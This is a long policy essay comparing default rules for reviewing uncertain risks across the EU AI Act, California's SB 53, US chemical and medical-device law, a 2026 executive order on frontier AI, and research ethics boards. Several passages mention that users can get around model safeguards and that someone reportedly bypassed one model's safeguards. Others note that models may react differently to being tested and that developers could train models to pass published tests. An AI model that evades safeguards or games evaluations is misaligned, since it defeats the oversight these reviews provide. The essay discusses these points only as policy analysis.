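1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will. It often learns this before training ends, because developers reserve computing power in advance, as Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112* explains.
2. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines.
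3. The Commission decides. If it rejects the arguments, the model keeps its classification.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

Article 52 offers this reassessment only for designated models. It does not offer one to a provider whose model crossed the threshold and who failed to persuade the Commission, even though that provider's case may improve as its model falls far behind the most advanced ones, which can happen within a year. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

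### A model just above the line

Developers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on 17 trillion tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Training will take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 2 per cent above the 10²⁵ threshold.

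If the company settles this plan in January and books the computer chips, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. There is no model to test yet, but the company can use smaller models it trained the same way to forecast that the new one will be well behind the best on the market. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a reliable forecast of this would be a strong argument. If the forecast is too uncertain to convince the Commission, the company has to follow the stricter rules, even though nobody has observed anything dangerous.

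With 16 trillion tokens, training would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and the company would not have to notify anyone. The Commission would have to find out about the model and justify a designation, using criteria such as its size, training data and training computation. So 6 per cent less data moves the burden from the company to the regulator, although the model's abilities are just as uncertain in both cases. The company could drop a trillion tokens to stay below the threshold, but later training also counts towards the total and could still push the model over it.

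### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Critics object that training computation measures how much work went into a model, not how dangerous it is. The European Commission partly conceded this in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), accepting that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks, for example because they reach many people or because of scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

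A fixed threshold also produces more misses and more false alarms over time. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a model trained with that amount would no longer trigger the presumption. Computing power also gets cheaper, so more companies will train unremarkable models that exceed the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

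Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They wanted governments to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

The best argument for using computation is that the company knows the amount before training starts, when no test result exists. A false alarm also does fairly little harm, because it leads to tests and paperwork, not a ban. Missing a dangerous model is more worrying, since a model below the threshold gets this scrutiny only if the Commission designates it. Computation is a reasonable way to decide which models to look at first, but the EU's scheme will work well only if the Commission uses its power to designate dangerous models below the threshold.

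### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

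The Commission's AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent some providers formal questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission didn't name the companies, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. More than 30 other requests concerned copyright and training data. The 60-member scientific panel that can alert the Commission to risky models has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

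These first steps were inquiries, not designations. Outsiders may find it hard to learn how often providers rebut the presumption. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the arguments it accepted, so the only public sign of a successful rebuttal might be the model's absence from the list. By contrast, anyone can look up how often EPA dropped its extra safety factor for children and ask whether that was too often.

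### Safety margins and similar models

Classifying a model as posing systemic risk doesn't determine whether it is safe enough to release. To decide this, providers can follow the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the Act's requirements that the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign up to the chapter define levels for each systemic risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

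The Code requires signatories to include a safety margin in that judgment. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose two signatories each set their limit at a model that doubles a novice's rate of success. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase, below the limit, but the 95 per cent interval ran up to 2.62. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, so one signatory could use the estimate and decide the limit hasn't been reached, while the other could use the top of the interval and decide that it has.

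The Code relaxes its requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Broadly, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference between the two that would increase the risk. The provider then doesn't need the independent evaluators that the Code normally requires. This saves effort for minor updates, and it is reasonable to start from what is known about comparable systems. But this approach relies on benchmarks to reveal the differences that matter, and even successive versions of a model may react differently to being tested, as the small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggested.

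Much depends on the company's judgment, so it matters who in the company makes it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code under which providers assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for providing assurance about them. It also covers the duty to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

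Following the Code has less legal force than following an official EU technical standard. Regulators presume that a company that meets such a standard complies with the law. The Omnibus states that codes of practice don't grant this presumption, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### California's SB 53

California passed its own law on advanced models, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The law, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the model and developer thresholds are meant to spare less capable systems and smaller companies.

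Under California's AI safety law, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments, and it must tell the state about serious safety incidents. It doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as choosing transparency and disclosure over restrictions on what models can do.

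The EU's two triggers are presumptions, but SB 53's threshold is a definition, so a developer above it can't escape by proving that its model is harmless. That would be a serious flaw if the duties were heavy, but publishing a report on a harmless model does little damage. SB 53's threshold is also harder to change. The Commission can change the EU's threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

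| | EU: high-risk uses | EU: systemic-risk models | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the stricter rules | An intended use on the Annex III list | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a designation | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Who bears the burden | The provider documents an exception, then the authority needs a reason to challenge it | The provider above the line, the Commission below it | Nobody, because there is nothing to rebut |
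| How the stricter rules stop applying | The provider finds that an exception applies | The Commission accepts the provider's arguments or ends a designation | The developer's revenue falls below the limit, or the legislature changes the law |
| Position in December 2026 | Delayed until December 2027 | In force | In force |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that although companies are legally bound by their own commitments, California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general.

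*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and 12 co-authors, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, is more favourable to SB 53. It defends the law as a way to produce the evidence that later policies will need, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But it also concedes much of the criticism, acknowledging that California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The state also has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports to look at first.

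A framework's details matter most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose the company with the Monday deadline is large enough for SB 53 to apply. If its framework counts an unclear result on biological weapons as reaching the threshold, the company has to treat the result that way. If the framework doesn't cover unclear results, the company can launch on Monday and publish a report describing the tests. A company with a strict rule can also loosen it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore leaves the default for unknowns to each developer, and a developer that writes a strict one takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids.

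## Missing information, deadlines and release from strict review

SB 53 lets each developer decide what to do about an unclear result. Some older American laws set one rule for everyone. They also specify what happens if the reviewer never answers and how a product leaves the strict class, both of which determine how strict a presumption is in practice. New chemicals allow an unusually direct comparison of lenient and strict defaults, because Congress replaced one with the other in 2016. Medical devices have had a strict default for decades. The arrangement for frontier AI models dates from June 2026, and very little of it is public.

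| | If information is missing | If the reviewer misses the deadline | How a product gets out of strict review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | The agency may propose limits, but only if it can also show a possible risk or heavy exposure | The maker can start production | The maker waits 90 days |
| New chemicals since 2016 | The agency must impose limits | The maker keeps waiting and gets its fee back | The agency finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk |
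| New types of medical device | The device stays in the strictest class | The maker keeps waiting | The maker shows that lighter rules are enough |
| Frontier AI models | Not public | Not public, though the developer is free to release under the order | Not public |

### New chemicals before 2016

In 1971, a White House advisory council complained that pollution laws dealt with problems only after they had appeared (McLean, 2020, *Three Years After*). Congress responded in 1976 with the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. If EPA did nothing, the company could start when the 90 days ended.

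Suppose a company planned to sell a new solvent and nobody had studied whether it was toxic. Before EPA could restrict the solvent because studies were missing, it also had to find that the solvent might present an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts would reach people or the environment. EPA could still argue from the solvent's resemblance to known chemicals, but the less anyone knew about a substance, the harder it was to show that it might be risky.

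Even then, EPA could only propose an order. If the company filed detailed objections within 30 days, the order did not take effect and EPA had to seek an injunction, according to the amendment notes that GovInfo publishes with the statute.

EPA rarely reached that stage. Companies had filed 40,151 of these notices by June 2016, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. EPA issued about one consent order for every 23 notices, or 1,729 in total. These orders set limits that the company accepts. Companies withdrew another 2,082 notices when EPA was about to act. EPA estimated that it made a formal finding on about 20 per cent of submissions and dropped the rest from further review, which left the makers free to sell those chemicals.

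EPA could drop a chemical after looking at it. Its staff may have seen no cause for concern or had too little evidence to go on, and the totals don't separate the two. Many of the chemicals also never reached production, since EPA received only about 14,200 notices that manufacture had begun.

### From "and" to "or"

The Lautenberg Act, which amended TSCA in June 2016, requires EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production starts. EPA can find that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk or that it is not likely to present one. A middle category covers cases that EPA can't settle, including any chemical for which the available information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of its effects.

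The old law had a similar phrase but used "and" to join it to the requirement of possible risk or heavy exposure. Congress changed "and" to "or". The law firm Bergeson & Campbell noted at the time that this let EPA regulate "based merely on a lack of information". Congress also replaced "may issue a proposed order" with "shall issue an order", and removed the company's power to block an order by objecting. EPA now has to act on the unstudied solvent, and it can do so without going to court first.

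The order only has to be strict enough to protect against an unreasonable risk. EPA might cap the amount of solvent produced and require respirators for the workers who handle it until the company finishes an inhalation study. The company can sell the solvent in the meantime if it obeys the order. EPA is not allowed to consider costs when it judges the risk, so it has to ignore the product's benefit and the cost of delay, two of the six quantities in the earlier calculation of when review is worthwhile.

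Congress wrote a similar default for chemicals already on the market. EPA sorts them into high and low priority, and it must choose high if it lacks the information to justify low within the time allowed. A high priority leads to a full risk evaluation, which can take three and a half years or longer. The chemical stays on sale during the evaluation, so missing information leads to more scrutiny but no immediate limits.

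By 1 July 2025, EPA had completed 2,299 reviews of new chemicals and new uses under the amended law, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

| Outcome since June 2016 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 787 | 34 per cent |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,016 | 44 per cent |
| Not allowed, or not until further testing | 23 | 1 per cent |
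| Withdrawn by the company | 473 | 21 per cent |

Restrictions are about ten times as common as consent orders were under the old law, although the old figure is based on notices received and the new one on completed reviews. Refusals are very rare, and a federal appeals court cancelled nine of those 23 orders in March 2024. EPA groups its restrictions together, so it is unclear how many are based on missing information alone and how many on signs of danger.

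The wording of the law also gave EPA wide discretion. In the 2019 fiscal year, EPA allowed 66 per cent of the chemicals it dealt with onto the market without restrictions, compared with 14 per cent in 2023 under the same statute. The chemicals may have differed, but such a large change suggests that EPA changed its view of how much information is enough. The strictness of a default for insufficient information therefore depends on what the reviewer considers sufficient.

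### What happened to the 90 days

EPA still has 90 days to decide, and it can extend this by up to 90 more for good cause. If it misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay. It must still make a finding, and the company can't start until it does.

Most reviews now run late. On 28 May 2026, 416 of the 453 new chemicals under review had passed the 90-day mark and 307 had been waiting for more than a year, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the whole backlog, apparently including applications for exemptions, at 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January.

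A snapshot like this exaggerates the typical delay because chemicals that get quick decisions have already left the queue. Dividing the number waiting by the number that leave each year gives a better estimate. EPA had 436 notices pending in July 2025 and completed 216 in the 2024 fiscal year, which implies an average wait of about two years. Under the old law, a company that heard nothing could start production after three months.

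EPA isn't responsible for all of the delay. In July 2025, a third of the pending notices were held up by companies, which owed EPA information in 59 cases and a signature on an order in 86. Congress had also given EPA about five times as many findings to make as before. The refund does little to speed up the work, since it takes money from an agency that is already behind.

Companies now submit far fewer new chemicals. They filed 589 standard notices in the 2015 fiscal year, 416 in 2017 and 167 in 2024. The American Chemistry Council blames uncertainty about review times, which is plausible and fits the timing. But companies may also be avoiding the restrictions themselves, or dropping chemicals that would not have passed a proper review. These explanations have very different implications for whether the law is working.

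Companies that make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption from the full process. EPA is supposed to review these applications within 30 days, but it has missed that deadline too. Exemptions of various kinds account for more than half of all applications, and EPA has granted 2,048 of the 2,592 it has dealt with since 2016. A small production volume limits how many people a dangerous chemical can reach, so it is a sensible reason for lighter review even when nobody knows much about the chemical.

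In 2026, both chambers of Congress considered drafts that would change the law again. The House draft would make it harder for EPA to ask for more time, according to Borst's *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (2026). EPA currently has to consider any use that it can reasonably foresee. Under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), it would have to consider a foreseen use only if that use was "more likely than not". If there was a 40 per cent chance that people would spray the solvent indoors, EPA could leave that use out of its assessment, however much harm it might do.

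Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reports that the Senate draft focuses on new chemicals and would extend EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years. That power was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Without it, EPA would have less money for reviews and no fees to refund when a review was late.

### Medical devices and the De Novo route

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices into three classes. Class I includes simple devices like bandages, class II includes most powered wheelchairs, and class III includes devices such as pacemakers. The maker of a class III device generally needs full approval based on its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most class II devices go through a shorter process, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the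 market.

A new type of device has no predicate, so by law it goes into class III automatically, whatever its actual risk. A harmless gadget that resembles nothing on the market starts in the same class as a pacemaker. This presumption is based purely on novelty and doesn't require the FDA to suspect a risk.

Congress created a way out in 1997, called De Novo classification. The maker has to show that the general rules for all devices, alone or with special rules for its type of device, provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it moves the device to class I or II, and later makers can use it as a predicate. At first a company had to apply under the equivalence route and fail before it could request De Novo classification, but Congress dropped that requirement in 2012.

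The FDA is supposed to decide within 120 days. If it doesn't, the device stays in class III and the company still can't sell it. Under an agreement with industry, the FDA aims to decide 70 per cent of requests within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company.

### IDx-DR

IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels that can lead to blindness. In 2018 it became the first device the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months.

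*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course, because that is how clinics would use the system. The developers froze the software before the trial began. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results.

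The analysis covered 819 people. The FDA's summary of its decision gives these results.

| | Specialists found more than mild disease | Specialists did not |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR said to see a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR said to return in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The software caught 173 of 198 cases (87.4 per cent, against a target of 85) and correctly cleared 556 of 621 people without the disease (89.5 per cent, against a target of 82.5). With only 198 cases, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate ran from about 82 to 92 per cent, so the true rate could have been a little below the target.

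The researchers deliberately recruited some people at higher risk, and 24 per cent of those analysed had the disease. In a clinic where only 10 per cent had it, fewer than half of the people IDx-DR referred would need a specialist. But a false alarm leads to an unnecessary eye appointment, and a miss usually means a delay until the next annual test. Those harms are moderate, which is a good reason not to review the software as strictly as a pacemaker.

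IDx, which made the software and was founded by Abràmoff, paid for the trial. The frozen software and separate grading reduced the company's ability to influence the result, and the FDA could examine the data. The agency granted the request in April 2018, about three months after receiving it, and put IDx-DR in class II with special rules for software testing, clinical evidence and user training.

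Later retinal systems could use the shorter route, and the FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Their makers didn't have to argue about the class because IDx-DR's review had already settled it, but the special rules for this type of device still require clinical evidence that the software works. EyeArt's maker ran its own trial with more than 900 people. Viz.ai's software for alerting doctors to possible strokes, which also went through De Novo in 2018, opened a similar path for other programs that flag urgent scans.

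By July 2025, the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, the great majority of which had come through the equivalence route. For the year to September 2026, the standard fee was $26,067 for an equivalence notice, compared with $173,782 for a De Novo request and $579,272 for a full class III application. The first company to challenge the presumption pays most of the cost of removing it, and its rivals benefit. Companies may also claim equivalence to a device that was itself only equivalent to another, so that each generation moves further from the original evidence.

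De Novo is the clearest example here of a strict default with a workable way to leave strict review, but IDx-DR was easy to test because its developer made one claim about one disease, and a single trial could test that claim in the setting where doctors would use it. A general-purpose AI model has many uses, so a developer could more plausibly copy the approach for a specific unknown, such as whether the model helps novices with laboratory work, than for the safety of the whole model.

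### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that asks developers to give the federal government early access to their most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose.

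Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order doesn't specify what happens if the government hasn't finished after 30 days, or has finished without reaching a conclusion. The period also ends with release to the partners, so it doesn't limit how long the public may have to wait after that.

The order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The formal default is therefore release, because a developer can decline to take part or go ahead when the period ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this could leave gaps if major developers stayed out or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. Thirty days will probably be too short for some questions. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, took eight weeks, not counting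 recruitment and analysis.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework's details. The White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still confidential in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

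### Two models held back in June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two models already in use, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted under export control law, a separate power that doesn't depend on a developer's consent. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

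According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor software flaws, and argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It also said that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness of this kind.

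In effect, Anthropic argued that the likelihood ratio was close to 1, because both acceptable and dangerous models would show this sign. That is a good argument if Anthropic's description of the finding was accurate, but the company had an interest in describing it as minor. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether officials were responding to an unknown or to evidence of danger.

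Two weeks later, the government let some approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted all the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of these and future models. The company got its products out of strict review by negotiating, and nobody published a test that the models had failed in early June and passed by the end of the month.

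OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction. The company had been showing the model to officials for a month when they asked it to begin with a limited release. The limited release started on 26 June with around 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called its participation voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", as Fortune (2026) reported. The restricted period lasted about two weeks. It outlasted the 30 days if they began when officials first saw the model, but may not have if they began later, and nobody outside the process knows which date counts.

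### Discretion without published criteria

The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts that some review before release is reasonable, but in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) she argues that this arrangement gives officials discretion without creating a process anyone can rely on. She notes that in the GPT-5.6 case, no rule defined when the clock started, what would justify an extension or what would happen when time ran out.

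A default rule has to let people predict what will happen before they know which product is involved. A developer with an inconclusive cyber test can't do that under Executive Order 14409. The order's text suggests that the developer may release the model, but the events of June suggest that it should wait for a call from the government. Officials may have good reasons for each decision, but a developer can't plan around reasons it hasn't seen, and Congress can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

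The strongest defence of secrecy is that attackers would learn from published tests what the government can and can't detect, and developers could train their models to pass. This justifies hiding the tests, but not the deadline or the consequence of an unclear result. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

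Secrecy also puts small companies at a disadvantage, because they have to guess what evidence officials want, while a large company that has read the rules can prepare it. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government largely left out the developers of open-source models when it previewed the framework.

The administration has since added another voluntary measure. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord promising safety policies, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None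 of these dates is a deadline for deciding about a particular model.

### Deemed approval and deemed refusal

When a reviewer misses a deadline, the application is treated as approved under deemed approval and as refused under deemed refusal. The old chemicals law used deemed approval. The current one and the De Novo route have much the same effect as deemed refusal, except that the applicant has no refusal to appeal. In England, a builder whose ordinary planning application has gone unanswered for eight weeks can appeal as though the council had refused it. A chemical company whose application is still pending at the EPA can't do this. It could sue over the delay, but winning would normally get it a decision, not permission to sell.

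Deemed approval puts pressure on the reviewer to find a problem before the deadline. An overworked agency will concentrate on whatever looks worst and leave the rest unexamined, as EPA did for most of 40 years. Applicants don't wait long, but products with unknown risks are approved. The deadline can also make a reviewer refuse a product on weak evidence, or press the applicant to agree to more time, to avoid approving it by default. The applicant has little reason to volunteer studies that might prompt questions.

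Deemed refusal shifts the pressure to the applicant. The reviewer can take longer without letting anything dangerous through, and may get less blame for a delay than for a disaster. The applicant has reason to supply good evidence quickly, but also to accept whatever conditions will end the wait. Some of EPA's current restrictions may therefore go further than the evidence requires, because a company that loses money every month may accept a strict order rather than wait another year for a fair one.

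The better choice depends partly on what is left in the queue. Suppose 100 systems arrive and the reviewer can finish 40 before the deadline. As in the earlier example, each dangerous system does $1 billion of harm, and review catches half of the dangerous systems. Suppose also that a year's delay costs $10 million for each safe system and that there are no false alarms.

| Share of the other 60 that are dangerous | Harm prevented by making them wait for review | Cost of delaying the safe ones |
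|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $1.5 billion | $570 million |
| 1 per cent | $300 million | $594 million |

Deemed refusal is better in the top row and deemed approval in the bottom row. They break even at about 2 per cent. If a reviewer can spot the 40 most suspicious systems and examine those first, the unexamined systems will be safer, which favours deemed approval. If the reviewer can't tell which systems are suspicious, as often happens with unknowns, the unexamined systems are as dangerous as the examined ones, and the case for deemed refusal is stronger.

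De Mooy wants AI review to have a maximum length and "a default to release at expiration". The government could continue a restriction only by citing a specific legal power and giving its reasons. This rule would have forced officials to explain themselves in June. But if 30 days passed without an answer, the rule would have the same weakness as the 1976 chemicals law. She reduces this problem by allowing other outcomes, including limited deployment and a "bounded delay pending additional evidence", but a reviewer must choose one before the deadline.

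The rule could instead allow a limited release when the reviewer misses the deadline. If the reviewer had not decided by day 30, the developer could supply the model to a fixed number of vetted customers, with monitoring, until the reviewer either cleared it or gave reasons for stopping it. The developer would earn some money and produce some evidence in the meantime, and the reviewer could no longer block a product by doing nothing. EPA's orders already let companies sell under limits while they finish their tests, but only after EPA has acted. A limited release would still be a poor default for publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall them once a customer leaks them.

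## How review boards decide what needs fuller review

Few boards have time to examine every case closely, so they sort cases before judging them. Often one person does the sorting, before much is known about the case. A board can apply strict standards to everything it examines and still miss a risky case because someone sorted it wrongly. Research ethics boards, biosafety committees and US government agencies that use AI have written rules for this step. The rules differ over who may clear a case alone, who must send it to a higher level, and who must explain a decision in writing.

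### Three routes through a research ethics board

In the United States, most federally funded research on people needs approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board, before it starts. The rules, known as the Common Rule, are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). A board has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. The Common Rule has three routes for studies, and three sleep studies could each take a different one.

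| Study | Route | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous questionnaire for adults | Exempt | The study needs no approval from the board |
| Small blood samples from healthy adults | Expedited | The chair or an experienced member can approve it |
| A sleeping drug that nobody has tried on people | Full board | A majority of the members at a meeting |

A questionnaire that records names and asks about drug use can be exempt from fuller review only if a board member checks that the researchers will protect the answers.

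A new study can get expedited review only if its procedures are on a list that the Department of Health and Human Services publishes and it involves no more than "minimal risk". Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine medical examination. A non-exempt study with an unlisted procedure goes to the full board even if the procedure is harmless. New kinds of research therefore get fuller review simply for being new, much as new types of medical device start in the strictest class.

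A reviewer on the expedited route can approve a study or demand changes, but only the full board can reject it, which must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. Although this is a safety rule, it guards more against wrong rejections than wrong approvals. That makes sense because the route is for low-risk studies. A wrong approval will usually do little harm, whereas a lone reviewer with the power to reject could end a project without anyone else discussing it.

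University officials outside the board can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it hasn't.

### The 2018 change to expedited review

Under the old Common Rule, a study on the list of eligible research qualified for expedited review only if the reviewer found that it involved no more than minimal risk. An online copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Expedited review procedures for certain kinds of research* still has the old wording. The government published a revised rule in January 2017 and amended it twice in 2018, according to the *Annotated Comparison of the Pre-2018 Common Rule with the Revised Common Rule*. Under these "2018 Requirements", which most boards had to follow from January 2019, a listed study qualifies unless the reviewer determines that it involves more than minimal risk. If the reviewer does, the board must keep a record of the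 rationale.

The change matters when the reviewer can't tell whether a study involves more than minimal risk. Suppose a university receives 1,000 listed studies, its reviewers are unsure about 200 of them, and 10 of those 200 do involve more than minimal risk.

| | Studies that go to the full board | Risky studies that one person reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 200, of which 190 didn't need to | 0 |
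| New rule | 0 | 10 |

In this example, the new rule is better unless a full-board review of a risky study does more than 20 times as much good as a review costs. A single reviewer still checks the ten risky studies, using the same approval criteria as the full board.

The presumption is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Under the rule, a board "may" use the expedited route, so a cautious board can apparently still send listed studies to its full meeting. The list also includes an older warning against treating a study as minimal risk just because its procedures appear there, and the research company Sabai (2026) distributes a copy that still has this warning. A reviewer who reads both the rule and the list could reasonably be unsure which to follow.

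The revised rule treats later checks the same way. Boards used to review ongoing studies at least once a year. They no longer have to do this for studies that qualified for expedited review, and a board that does it anyway must record why.

### How boards treat ambiguous studies

Several studies from before the revision found that boards disagreed about what counted as minimal risk. *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?* (Shah et al., 2004) surveyed 188 board chairs, who were all applying the same federal definition, about procedures on healthy children. Most (81 per cent) rated a single blood draw as minimal risk. For an allergy skin test, 23 per cent chose minimal risk, 43 per cent a minor increase over it, and 27 per cent more than a minor increase.

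These differences change which kind of review a study gets. In *Problematic Variation in Local Institutional Review of a Multicenter Genetic Epidemiology Study*, McWilliams and colleagues (2003) followed one cystic fibrosis study through 31 boards. The boards rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven used expedited review and 24 sent it to a full meeting.

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) describes a similar experience with an observational study at 43 veterans' hospitals and clinics. One board exempted the study, ten expedited it, 31 gave it full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours getting approval.

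No one can check these verdicts against a correct answer, so the figures don't prove that the majority of boards were too strict, but the boards can't all have been right. If the cystic fibrosis study was minimal risk, 24 boards probably gave it more review than it needed, and if it wasn't, seven gave it too little. The larger number on the strict side suggests that boards in doubt tend to choose more review. They have good reason to, since a board that approves a harmful study may end up in the news, while the burden of an unnecessary meeting falls mostly on the researcher. The 2018 wording was meant to correct this habit.

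### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Biologists faced much greater uncertainty in the early 1970s, when they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Nobody had seen recombinant DNA harm anyone, but there was no evidence that it was safe.

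| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to pause some experiments, including those with tumour viruses |
| February 1975 | About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment |
| June 1976 | The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict guidelines for the research it funded |
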